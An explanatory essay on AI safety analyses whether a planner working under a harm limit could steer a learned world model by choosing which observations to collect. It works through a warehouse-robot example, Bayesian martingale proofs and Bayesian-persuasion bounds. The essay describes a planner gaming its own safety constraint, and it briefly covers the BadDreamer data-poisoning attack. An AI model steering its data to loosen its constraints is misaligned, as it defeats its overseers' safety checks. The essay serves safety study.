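# Can a constrained planner bias a separately learned world model by choosing its data?

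## How a constrained planner comes to choose the world model's data

Several proposals for safe AI use separate components for predicting the results of actions and for choosing actions. A world model predicts what will happen, given a situation and an action. A planner uses these predictions to choose actions, and a learner revises the world model from recorded data. One attraction of this split is that the planner's goals cannot directly change the predictions. For example, a planner that would gain if the model predicted that a dangerous shortcut was safe cannot edit the model to make that prediction. But the learner works from observations, and the planner's actions determine which observations it gets.

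This indirect route matters most when the planner works under a safety constraint such as a harm limit, which forbids any action whose predicted probability of harm exceeds a set value. The limit is only as strict as the predictions it relies on. If the planner's choice of what to observe can lead the learner to hypotheses under which few actions look dangerous, the planner can loosen its own constraint without breaking it. For that to happen, the planner's actions must shape the data, the data must change the model, the change must lower predicted harm enough to allow actions the limit would otherwise forbid, and the planner must choose its actions for that effect. No experiment seems to have tested all these steps together, so the evidence for each has to be assessed separately.

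For example, a delivery robot might carry packages from storage to dispatch along a warehouse's main corridor. A side passage would save several minutes, but forklifts may use it. The robot has a harm limit of 5%, so it must not enter any area where the predicted probability of harming someone is higher. (A real warehouse would need a much lower limit, but 5% keeps the arithmetic easy.) The world model predicts 8% for the passage, so the robot takes the main corridor. The limit binds here, meaning that it rules out an action the planner would otherwise take. The robot could use the passage if the world model later predicted 5% or less.

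### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), gives the fullest statement of this kind of design. It describes systems with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings, including how uncertain that description is. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper bound on a probability, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. In the warehouse, the model supplies the 8%, the specification is the 5% rule, and the verifier checks each proposed route against both and rejects the passage. The network that proposes routes can stay opaque because the guarantee applies to the routes it proposes.

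How strongly a guarantee "relative to the world model" holds in the real world depends on the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone proves that a policy (the rule by which the planner picks actions from what it has seen) meets the specification for n steps inside the model. Then the proof supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the policy meets it in the real world. With a 1% chance of error per step and 100 steps, that lower bound is about 37%.

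This dependence is one reason they want people to be able to audit the world model, or at least monitor it at run time. The model contains the designers' assumptions, which may hold only part of the time. Once these are written down, a regulator or an outside critic can dispute them. The model may also be easier to read than a policy, as in chess, where the rules are far simpler than a policy that plays well. The paper's scale of world models runs from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (no model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world). A trained black-box simulator reaches only level 1, while causal models that human experts have fully audited reach level 3. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a UK research programme, requires teams of humans to audit the models, because certification rests on them as its "root of trust". It also gives a harm limit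 as an example of a specification, namely an upper bound on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences.

An audit can still miss a world model's errors if it tests the wrong situations. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines game-playing systems whose world model is a computer program. The program goes into use once it predicts every move correctly on a sample of randomly played games. But a competent planner heads for deep, rare positions, and the program can be wrong about those even after passing the test. Auditors who sampled only ordinary trips through the warehouse could likewise miss errors about the side passage.

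In 2026 the framework remains a research agenda, and the UK programme that set out to demonstrate it has changed course. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. By November 2025 the programme had called off its machine-learning phase. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and that many of the capabilities ARIA had meant to pay for would probably soon arrive anyway. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that the £18 million set aside for that phase will go to mathematical tooling instead, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow is less likely than before. The programme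 is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it has a budget of £59 million, has dropped a planned second call for applications that control physical systems, and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

The turn to cybersecurity makes the work less useful for the present question, because a proof about the code on an Android phone does not usually need a model that learns from what the code does. The first round of physical applications will run to completion, and Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and industrial control. But a large demonstration of a planner that acts under a harm limit and uses a learned world model now looks further off than it did in 2024.

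### How the learner revises the model

Engineers can sometimes write a world model by hand, but where the surroundings are too complex, Dalrymple and colleagues consider learning it from data. Many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. In theory, Bayesian inference avoids this problem by keeping a probability for every hypothesis instead of committing to one. The learner's probabilities before it sees given data are its prior, and those afterwards are its posterior. Exact inference usually takes too much computation, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose approximating the posterior with neural networks and sampling methods.

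To get the posterior by Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one.

Suppose the robot's learner has two hypotheses about the side passage. If the passage is *busy*, forklifts drive through it all day and a crossing harms someone with probability 20%. If it is *quiet*, nothing drives there and a crossing harms nobody. The learner's prior for busy is 40%, so it predicts harm with probability 0.4 × 20% = 8%, the figure that made the limit bind.

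The robot can safely stop at the mouth of the passage and record a minute of sound. The microphone picks up an engine 70% of the time if the passage is busy, and 20% of the time if it is quiet, because noise carries from the rest of the building. Suppose the recording contains no engine. The prior times the likelihood is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for busy and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for quiet, so the posterior for busy is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48) = 20%, and the predicted harm drops to 4%. Hearing an engine would have raised both figures.

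| Recording | Chance, given the prior | Posterior for busy | Predicted harm | Side passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 60% | 20% | 4% | cleared |
| Engine | 40% | 70% | 14% | still forbidden |

The passage has not changed, the recording is accurate, and the learner's calculations are correct. But the planner decided whether, when and where to listen, and one silent minute can turn a forbidden action into a permitted one.

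### Once round the loop

The robot now repeats the same cycle each day. The planner compares the routes, finds the side passage forbidden and picks the main corridor, with or without a stop to listen. The robot drives that route, and the learner revises the world model using what the sensors record along the way. The next morning the planner uses the revised model, and the set of permitted routes may have changed.

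The planner can shape the data without aiming to. A robot that keeps to the main corridor because the limit binds will leave the learner with hundreds of records of the corridor and none of the passage. A planner steers the learner when it chooses actions for their effect on what the learner will conclude, such as sending the robot to listen because a silent recording would open the shortcut. Unintended shaping and steering can produce identical trip logs. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) calls for logs that also keep predicted futures, blocked actions, model updates and rollbacks. An investigator would need at least those records to see that the limit was binding, that the model then changed, and that the limit then stopped binding.

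How much room the planner has depends on when the learner runs.

In the simplest arrangement, a developer trains the world model once on a fixed dataset and then freezes it. This is a safeguard because nothing the planner does afterwards can change the model. But an earlier policy collected the dataset, and the model still reflects how that policy tended to act.

Many systems could instead learn in batches. The developer gathers a month of trips, retrains the model, tests it and redeploys it. The planner then influences the model through a month of behaviour at a time, and people can examine what changed during the pause between batches. Dalrymple and colleagues make a suggestion that would fit here, which is to deploy the system for a limited period and then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The pause helps only if the reviewers ask the right questions.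 *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a system by Gokhale and colleagues in which a critic reviews completed runs, turns unsafe or inefficient behaviour into new constraints on the planner, and removes rules that trigger too often. Some of those rules may well be bad, but a useful limit also triggers often when the planner keeps running into it. This system changes the planner's constraints rather than a world model's estimates, so it is only an analogy for the warehouse case.

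When the world model is updated continuously, each observation can alter the next plan. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes this setting, with an agent that refines its world model from its own experience and a verifier that tracks how far to trust the model. Delgrange also uses a warehouse robot as an example. After training in the main corridor, the robot finds a rarely visited shortcut that its model predicts is safe, although forklifts it has never met drive there. The verifier is supposed to mark such a route as uncertified. The model's optimism comes from missing data alone, without any steering, whereas the learner in the running case starts out too cautious. In Delgrange's design, a shrinking safety margin can also make the verifier redirect exploration or request more data, so the planner would not be the only component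 that influences what the learner sees. The paper sets out an agenda and reports no experiments on it.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow more than one of these arrangements. They write that training can continue at run time, but there they mean computing the posterior more accurately. Elsewhere they cite methods that revise a theory as new data come in, and for self-driving cars they expect to learn parts of the model from interactions. They also want a monitor that disables the system, or hands over to a backup, when observations contradict the model. This monitor can check predictions only against what the robot observes, so it has little evidence about the passage until the robot enters it.

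### Choosing observations and falsifying them

Software on the robot could bring the predicted harm down to 4% more crudely, by deleting the engine from the sound file or changing the 40% to 20% in the world model. The concern here is only the choice of which true observations to make. Access controls and tamper-evident logs can, at least in principle, stop deletion and editing, but they cannot stop selection, because a working robot has to be somewhere at any given time. It might, for instance, always listen at noon, when the forklift drivers are at lunch, though a learner whose hypotheses include lunch breaks would discount that silence.

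*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) surveys 163 works and shows where this kind of selection fits among the known risks. It sorts the works by six stages of a loop: the system takes in data, represents the present, predicts what will happen, chooses a plan, carries it out, and uses feedback to revise the model. The survey also gives a general chain from a first error to a harm, which ends with a term for the resulting change in future observations, memory or training data. The planner influences the learner through the part of the loop that leads from feedback and update back to data and observations.

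On data, the survey focuses mainly on coverage, meaning whether the records contain the outcome of a particular action in a particular situation. A thousand photographs of the side passage show little about what happens when the robot drives into it. The survey separates gaps that open because the world changes from gaps that open because an optimising policy picks actions the earlier data did not cover. Studies of simulated tasks have documented the second kind well as a cause of model error and poor performance, but they do not measure how often it leads to accidents.

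The harm limit can itself introduce misleading data. Suppose the planner proposes the side passage, a safety filter substitutes the main corridor, and the trip ends without incident. If the log pairs the proposed action with the outcome, the learner receives evidence that the passage is safe even though the robot never went there. Every time the limit binds, the log gains another misleading record. Wang and colleagues cite a simulation study, Recovery RL, in which the labelling of such interventions affected how well an agent learned its task, but that study did not retrain a world model on mislabelled records. This would be a logging error rather than steering by the planner, but it does push the model towards treating forbidden actions as safe. Logging the action actually taken would prevent it.

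The survey also finds little evidence on whether a safe system stays safe through repeated updates to its world model. Existing studies mostly measure forgetting and task performance.

The survey separates attacks, which include falsified data, from failures without an attacker. In one attack, BadDreamer, the attacker inserts a rider into training video but keeps the original continuation, without the rider, as the outcome to predict. The model learns to leave a plainly visible person out of its forecasts. Such an attack needs an adversary who can alter the training examples. Steering fits neither category, because the records are all genuine and no outsider has touched them, but the planner chooses them for a purpose.

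## Proof that correct Bayesian learning has no expected direction

When the warehouse robot stopped to listen, silence was the likelier result, and it opened the side passage. Silence had a 60% chance and would lower the probability of *busy* from 40% to 20%. Hearing an engine had a 40% chance but would move the probability further, to 70%. The expected posterior was therefore 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40%, exactly the prior, so listening did not push the world model towards *quiet* on average.

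A better microphone or a longer recording would change the possible results but not their average. The same is true of any other test, as long as the learner applies Bayes' rule exactly to a complete record. This is the best reason to doubt that a planner could steer a well-built learner, but it applies only to the link from the choice of data to the change in the model.

### How the policy drops out of the posterior

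*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns what its goal is while pursuing it. The paper expresses the probability of everything the agent does and sees as a product, and the same algebra applies to a world model.

A history h lists the actions a and observations o so far. The policy π gives the probability of each action after the history up to that point. An environment μ gives the probability of each observation after that history and action. In the warehouse, the candidates for μ are *busy* and *quiet*. For a history of two steps,

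P(h | π, μ) = P(a₁ | π) × P(o₁ | a₁, μ) × P(a₂ | a₁o₁, π) × P(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂, μ)

Longer histories add more factors of the same two kinds. Collect the factors that contain π into one number, K, and the factors that contain μ into another, L(μ). Bayes' rule then gives

P(μ | h) = P(μ) × K × L(μ) ÷ [sum over every environment ν of P(ν) × K × L(ν)]

K has the same value in every term, because the policy picks actions from the recorded history and has no other access to which environment is the real one. It therefore cancels:

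P(μ | h) = P(μ) × L(μ) ÷ [sum over every ν of P(ν) × L(ν)]

Suppose the planner sends the robot to listen on 90% of the mornings when the harm limit binds. A silent recording then has weight 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.108 under busy and 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432 under quiet, so the posterior for busy is 0.108 / 0.540 = 20%, as before. If the planner listens on 1% of those mornings, both weights shrink by the same factor and the posterior is still 20%. The planner's reason for listening doesn't change the posterior either, so a robot that listens only because silence would open the shortcut gets the same result as one that listens at random.

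The same holds for the decision to stop, even if a planner keeps recording until the predicted harm drops below 5% and then quits. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) explains that posterior odds do not depend on the stopping rule, a principle it traces to Barnard's work in the 1940s. Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, prove a general version for clinical trials. If each choice in the design depends only on the recorded history, and each outcome depends only on the current choice and the unknown quantity, the likelihood is proportional to that of a trial with a fixed plan. In their simulated example, one investigator commits to ten measurements, while another plans to stop after five if the average so far exceeds 1. The average does not exceed 1, so both end up with the same ten measurements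 and the same posterior mean of 0.89.

### Why the average posterior is the prior

Take any test a with possible results o. Before the test, the learner's probability for a result is P(o | a), the average of P(o | a, μ) over the hypotheses. If the result is o, the posterior for μ is P(μ) × P(o | a, μ) ÷ P(o | a). To get the expected posterior, multiply each possible posterior by the probability of its result and add them up:

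sum over o of P(o | a) × [P(μ) × P(o | a, μ) ÷ P(o | a)] = P(μ) × [sum over o of P(o | a, μ)] = P(μ)

The factor P(o | a) cancels, and the probabilities of all the results under μ add to one, so the answer does not depend on which test is run.

The same argument applies at each step in a sequence of tests. Whichever test the planner picks tomorrow in light of today's result, the expected value of tomorrow's posterior is today's posterior. This makes the sequence of posteriors a martingale. The predicted harm of any fixed action is also a martingale, because it is an average over the hypotheses. For the side passage, that average is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 14% = 8%. Armstrong and colleagues call such learning uninfluenceable, because its conclusions depend only on facts that the agent can discover but not alter. It is therefore not riggable in their sense, because no policy changes its expected conclusion.

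The expectation is calculated from the learner's own beliefs. The 60% chance of silence is an average of the 30% chance if the passage is busy and the 80% chance if it is quiet, weighted by the learner's prior. Someone who knew that the passage was busy would expect the learner's posterior for busy to average 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 70% = 55%. Someone who knew that it was quiet would expect 30%. The learner gives these two cases probabilities of 40% and 60%, so it expects 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 30% = 40%, the same as its prior.

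### Two tests of the same ramp

Suppose the learner assigns a 30% probability to a loading ramp being weak, in which case it will injure someone if the robot drives onto it. The planner can order one of two tests. Test A is a scan that flags 90% of weak ramps, but also 10% of sound ones. Test B is a search for visible cracks, which appear in half of weak ramps and no sound ones.

| Test and result | Chance, given the prior | Posterior for a weak ramp | Contribution to the average |
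|---|---|---|---|
| A: flag | 34% | 79.4% | 27% |
| A: no flag | 66% | 4.5% | 3% |
| B: crack | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| B: no crack | 85% | 17.6% | 15% |

If test A flags the ramp, the weights are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for weak and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for sound, so the probability that the ramp is weak is 0.27 / 0.34 = 79.4%. If test B produces no crack, the weights are 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.70, so the probability is 17.6%. For each test, the average of the updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the prior of 30%.

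The averages agree, but the spreads differ widely. A clean scan leaves a posterior of 4.5%, just under a 5% harm limit, while a clean crack inspection leaves one more than three times the limit. The theorem constrains the average posterior, but whether the harm limit is met depends on the posterior after a particular result.

### What happens on average when a hypothesis is true

The average posterior does shift once we condition on whether the ramp is actually weak. If it is weak, Test A flags it 90% of the time, and the posterior probability that it is weak averages 71.9% after Test A and 58.8% after Test B. If the ramp is sound, those averages fall to 12.0% and 17.6%. In all four cases, the true hypothesis gains probability on average.

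Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that this always happens unless the test is uninformative about the truth, in which case its probability stays level. They found the fact in a 1965 article by I. J. Good, who credited it to Turing, though none of the colleagues they asked had heard of it. Their proof uses logarithms, but a shorter one is possible. Write ρ for the probability of a result if the true hypothesis holds and λ for the learner's overall probability of that result. That result multiplies the true hypothesis's prior by ρ/λ, and it occurs with probability ρ, so on average the prior is multiplied by

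sum of ρ²/λ = 1 + sum of (ρ − λ)²/λ

A square is never negative, so the multiplier is at least one. A result raises the probability of a hypothesis when the hypothesis makes that result more likely than the learner expected. If the hypothesis is true, such results occur more often than the learner expected.

Bayesian learning raises the probability of the truth on average, but most single observations can still lower it slightly. Francetich and Kreps imagine a die with a 10% prior probability of being loaded so that a five comes up one time in five. If the die is loaded, a single throw has an 80% chance of showing another number, which lowers the probability that it is loaded to 9.6%. A five raises that probability enough to bring the average to 10.06%.

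The chance that the data badly mislead the learner is also limited. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) restates a bound that holds even when the data are not independent, as when a planner reacts to what it has seen. The chance that the posterior for the truth ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior is at most δ. If the side passage really is busy and the learner starts out giving that a probability of 40%, the chance that this probability ever drops below 4% is at most 10%, however long the learner keeps updating.

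A particular false hypothesis can still gain probability on average when there are three hypotheses, because it and the true one can both gain at the expense of the third. With only two, the false one loses whatever the true one gains. *Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2020) describes three states with equal priors and a signal that appears with probability 37.5% in state α, 75% in β and 50% in γ. Suppose α and β are two ways the warehouse passage could be dangerous, γ means it is safe, and α is true. Averaged over the signal's presence and absence, the probability of α rises from 33.3% to 37.1%, that of β falls to 28.7%, and that of the false hypothesis γ rises to 34.3%. Evidence that favours α over β tends to favour γ over β too, because γ's prediction is closer than β's to α's.

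The learner has moved towards the truth, but the total probability of danger has dropped from 66.7% to 65.7%. If the two dangers are equally harmful, predicted harm has dropped too. The drop is small, but it shows that a rising probability for the truth does not guarantee a more cautious prediction.

### What the proofs assume

The results rest on four assumptions:

- The learner receives the complete record from which the planner chose its actions.
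- The learner treats the planner's actions as interventions, so that choosing an action is not itself evidence about the world.
- One of the hypotheses is true and has a prior above zero.
- The learner updates exactly.

Statisticians have long studied the requirement for complete records. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, showed that a Bayesian can ignore the process that made some data missing if two conditions hold. The data must be "missing at random", meaning roughly that the chance of a gap depends only on values the analyst has, and the parameter of the missing-data process must be distinct from the quantity of interest. Rubin (1978), in *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects*, applied the idea to how experimenters sample subjects, assign treatments and record results. These mechanisms are ignorable when they are known probabilistic functions of recorded values. Otherwise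 the analyst has to model them. For the robot, the missing data are the observations it would have made in places it did not visit, and the planner is the mechanism that made them missing.

A small change to the records is enough to give learning an expected direction. Suppose the robot listens for two separate minutes and its software forwards only one recording, a silent one if there is one. The learner's update ignores the second minute, so a silent recording opens the passage just as before. But if the minutes are independent, at least one is silent 51% of the time in a busy passage and 96% of the time in a quiet one. The correct posterior for busy after a silent recording is therefore 0.204 / 0.780 = 26.2%, which makes the predicted harm 5.2% and would keep the passage shut. Over all outcomes, the learner's posterior for busy now averages 31%, down from a prior of 40%.

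The condition can fail even when no data is deleted. If a planner acts on information the learner never gets, such as a camera feed, its choices carry evidence that the learner overlooks. Kristensen and Parner rework their clinical trial with a stopping threshold that tends to be half a point below the true effect, as it might be if the investigator who set it knew something about the treatment. The trial continued when the halfway average was 0.77, which then suggests that the effect is at least about 1.27. Accounting for this raises the posterior mean on the same ten measurements from 0.89 to 1.62, closer to the simulation's true effect of 2.

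Ignorable selection can still leave the learner badly informed. If the robot never leaves the main corridor, and the reasons are fully in the record, its selection introduces no bias about the side passage, but the learner's probability that the passage is busy stays at the prior the designers chose. Relatedly, Rubin notes in the 1978 paper that some ignorable designs leave conclusions sensitive to the prior, and that randomisation is attractive because it limits that sensitivity.

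A model needs to treat the planner's actions as interventions when it has learned from someone who knew more than the planner does. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who always knows where the prize is and opens that box. The model then picks a box at random. If it treats its own pick as it would the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the box it picked, when the correct probability is still one half. The faulty formula keeps the factor P(action | hypothesis), which is informative only when the expert chooses the action. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, had already derived an update that counts past observations, but not the agent's own past actions, as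 evidence.

Suppose human drivers in the warehouse, who can see the forklift schedule, take the side passage on 80% of trips when it is quiet and 10% when it is busy. If the learner treated the robot's decision to enter as a driver's, it would cut the probability of busy from 40% to 7.7%, and the predicted harm to 1.5%, before the robot had moved. The planner could then loosen its limit just by proposing an action that would break it. The learner should still keep the factor for the drivers' own trips, because their choices carry information about whether the passage is busy, so it must treat the drivers' actions differently from the robot's.

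Only some of the results require one of the hypotheses to be true. The expected posterior equals the prior even if every hypothesis is false, because the expectation is calculated from the learner's own beliefs. But if none is true, there is no true hypothesis to gain probability, and the bound on misleading runs doesn't apply. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) warns that someone who keeps two hypotheses about a coin when the data contradict the model can sample until either one appears to have won.

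### How far neural networks are from exact updating

Exact updating is possible when the hypotheses are few enough to list. In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, the learner had to infer a string of ten zeros and ones, so it reweighted 1,024 possibilities after each observation. A neural network that predicts what cameras and microphones will record in a warehouse doesn't store a probability for each hypothesis. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts a single set of its weights to reduce prediction error. The result can depend on the order of the records, the size of the steps and the length of training, whereas an exact posterior is the same in any order. Training on new data can also make a network forget earlier data, while exact updating retains the earlier evidence.

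If a learner departs from Bayes' rule, even in a simple way, the choice of test can shift its beliefs in a predictable direction. For example, a learner might count each result twice, which roughly models a network that trains too long on its latest batch. Starting from a 30% prior that the ramp is weak, its average posterior is 33.4% after test A and 23.2% after test B, whereas exact updating would give 30% for both. A planner could therefore make the ramp look safer, on average, by choosing test B, the crack inspection.

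Like Dalrymple and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues would approximate the posterior with neural networks and sampling methods. They cite work on causal structures and language models as a sign that this is feasible, but their open problems include estimating the posterior efficiently and correcting for the errors that remain. Small errors would matter less if they were unrelated to the planner's objective. Bengio and colleagues ask how designers could ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The theorem does not answer this question because its assumptions exclude approximate learners.

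## Calculations of how far chosen tests can lift a harm limit

With a 5% harm limit, the scan (test A) clears the loading ramp 66% of the time, and a single crack inspection (test B) never does. A planner that would save time by using the ramp therefore does better by ordering the scan, although the expected posterior equals the 30% prior for both tests.

Economists have calculated how much someone can gain by choosing which tests are run. Their results are relevant to how a change in the world model leads to a looser harm limit. The economists assume that whoever chooses the tests is trying to get a particular decision, which may or may not be true of a real planner.

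### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%, and the judge convicts if it is 50% or above. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the results in full. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation always reveals the truth.

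The prosecutor can double that figure. Out of 100 defendants, the best investigation for this purpose incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant therefore has a chance of exactly 50% of being guilty, and the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why, but acquitting those 60 would produce just as many wrong verdicts as convicting them.

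The general method starts by plotting the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's final belief. The payoff is 0 below 50% and 1 from there on. An investigation splits the prior into possible posteriors whose probability-weighted average is the prior, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that every such split corresponds to some investigation. The prosecutor's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs at those posteriors, with the same weights. With two posteriors, it is the height at the prior of the straight line joining their points on the graph. The highest expected payoffs achievable across all priors form a curve called the concave closure. Here the best line runs from a payoff of 0 at 0% to a payoff of 1 at 50%, so the best expected payoff at the prior of 30% is 0.6.

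The cutoff makes a slanted investigation worthwhile. In another example from the same paper, a lobbyist funds a study for a politician who sets policy on a continuous scale. The lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or no study, depending on how closely their interests align, and never gains from a partly revealing one.

In the warehouse, the planner plays the role of the prosecutor, and the learner and the harm limit together play the role of the judge. A 5% limit corresponds to a judge who considers wrongly clearing one ramp as bad as wrongly forbidding 19. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the same framework to a misaligned AI that informs a human. That AI already knows the state of the world, whereas the planner here knows only what the learner knows.

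### The ceiling on clearance

Let p be the prior probability that the ramp is weak, e the harm limit, and q the chance that the limit clears the ramp after testing. The posterior for *sound* has to average 1 − p. It is at least 1 − e whenever the limit clears the ramp, and at least zero otherwise. So 1 − p ≥ q × (1 − e), which gives

q ≤ (1 − p) ÷ (1 − e)

With p = 30% and e = 5%, the ceiling is 0.70 / 0.95 = 73.7%. A perfect test would clear the ramp 70% of the time, so a slanted test can add at most 3.7 percentage points. The test that reaches the ceiling clears every sound ramp and 12.3% of the weak ones. A ramp it clears has exactly a 5% posterior probability of being weak, and any ramp that stays forbidden is certainly weak.

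Looser limits let the planner bias the results more through its choice of tests. A perfect test clears 70% of the ramps in every row of this table, and none of the ramps it clears are weak.

| Harm limit | Ceiling on clearance | Chance of clearing a weak ramp, at the ceiling | Weak ramps cleared per 100 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.7% | 2.4% | 0.7 |
| 5% | 73.7% | 12.3% | 3.7 |
| 20% | 87.5% | 58.3% | 17.5 |

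At a 20% limit, the planner's preference between the two real tests also reverses, from the scan to test B, the crack inspection. A clean result on test B leaves a posterior of 17.6%, which is now below the limit, so test B clears the ramp 85% of the time, while the figure for the scan is still 66%. But test B misses half of the weak ramps. Out of 100 ramps, it would clear 15 weak ones, and the scan would clear 3.

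A harm limit can be looser than it looks when the dangerous hypothesis, even if true, doesn't always lead to harm. A weak ramp always injures someone, but crossing a *busy* side passage harms someone only 20% of the time. A 5% limit on harm therefore clears the passage once the probability of *busy* falls to 25%. With a prior of 40%, the ceiling on the chance of clearing the passage is 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%. The best test for the planner would clear a busy passage half the time, while the minute of listening clears one 30% of the time.

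Suppose the planner has 100 candidate ramps, each with an independent 30% chance of being weak. At the 5% ceiling, it gets about 74 of them cleared, and on average at most 3.7 of those are weak. If the ramps came from a single batch and were all weak or all sound, the average would be the same, but there would be a 3.7% chance of clearing 100 weak ramps at once. If the planner needs only one cleared ramp, having two independent candidates can raise its chance of getting one from about 74% to 93%.

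None of this breaks the limit by the learner's estimate, since 3.7 of the 73.7 cleared ramps are weak, which is 5%. The designers agreed to a 5% risk on each action, and a planner that reaches the ceiling uses all of it. The estimate depends on the prior being right. If 60 of the 100 ramps were weak but the learner's prior was 30%, the same test would clear all 40 sound ramps and 7.4 weak ones, so almost 16% of the cleared ramps would be dangerous. Each weak ramp would still have a 12.3% chance of being cleared.

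The planner may not be able to reach the ceiling, because its choice of tests is limited. The working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) explicitly allows the prosecutor to choose any investigation, whereas a warehouse robot has only a few sensors and a few places to point them.

### Repeating a test until it clears

A planner cannot beat the ceiling by testing repeatedly and stopping at the first favourable posterior. The posterior for *sound* starts at 70% and, by the learner's reckoning, is a martingale, so its expected value stays at 70%. Suppose the planner stops once the posterior reaches 95%. Because the posterior is never negative, a chance of more than 70/95, or about 73.7%, of reaching that level would push the expected value above 70%, which is impossible.

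This is an instance of Ville's inequality, by which a nonnegative martingale that starts at M has at most an M/λ chance of ever reaching λ. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) traces the inequality to Ville's 1939 doctoral thesis. Results about stopping require a deadline or some other restriction on the stopping rule for many martingales, but *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that nonnegative martingales need no such restriction. The bound therefore covers a planner that has unlimited time and picks each test based on all earlier results.

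A similar argument limits the danger when the ramp really is weak. The odds of *sound* against *weak* start at 70 to 30, or 2.33. Each result multiplies those odds by its probability for a sound ramp divided by its probability for a weak one. If the ramp is weak, the average multiplier is at most one, because the probabilities for a weak ramp cancel. Clearance requires odds of 19, so the chance of ever reaching it is at most 2.33 / 19 = 12.3%. In general,

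P(cleared | harmful) ≤ [e ÷ (1 − e)] × [(1 − p) ÷ p]

*Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie, 2021) proves the same bound, which Kerridge published in 1963, by adding up the probabilities of all the ways sampling could stop. Fowlie notes that an experimenter who resolves to stop sampling only when the true hypothesis looks improbable might never stop.

Repeated scanning can bring the planner close to the ceiling. Suppose scan errors are independent and the planner keeps scanning until clean scans outnumber flags by one, which puts the posterior at 4.5%. A sound ramp is certain to reach that point eventually, while a weak ramp reaches it with probability 0.1 / 0.9 = 11.1%. The planner therefore gets clearance 73.3% of the time, up from 66% with one scan. Nearly all of the increase comes from sound ramps that the first scan wrongly flagged.

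Even test B can become useful when repeated. If each inspection has an independent 50% chance of finding a crack in a weak ramp, three clean inspections lower the posterior probability that the ramp is weak to 5.1%, just above the limit, and a fourth lowers it to 2.6%. Four inspections clear the ramp 71.9% of the time. If every inspection would miss the same cracks, repeating the test adds no information.

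These guarantees hold only if the prior gives the dangerous hypothesis a definite probability above zero and someone actually believes that prior. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, De Heide and Grünwald (2017) show that protection against optional stopping can fail when analysts choose priors by convention or for convenience, as De Heide and Grünwald say happens in most practical uses of Bayes factors. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, give an example from online experiments in which companies compare two versions of a product. Suppose an analyst starts with a flat prior, which spreads belief evenly over effects of every size, and stops as soon as the new version has a 95% posterior probability of being better. The false positive rate is then the same as if the analyst had kept checking an ordinary significance test until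 it came out positive. The posterior is a valid update, but nothing bounds the error rate. A world model with a vague default prior over its physical parameters could have the same problem.

### When the limit does not bind

The planner's incentive reverses when the prior is already below the limit. If the ramp has a 3% chance of being weak, the planner may use it under the 5% limit without any test, and testing can only remove that permission.

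| Test ordered | Ramp cleared | Weak ramps cleared per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3 |
| B (crack inspection) | 98.5% | 1.5 |
| A (scan) | 87.6% | 0.3 |
| Perfect | 97% | 0 |

A planner that gains only from clearance would order no test. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that if there is no information the prosecutor would choose to share, no investigation helps the prosecutor. The planner only has to leave the ramp uninspected, without hiding anything or looking for a favorable test.

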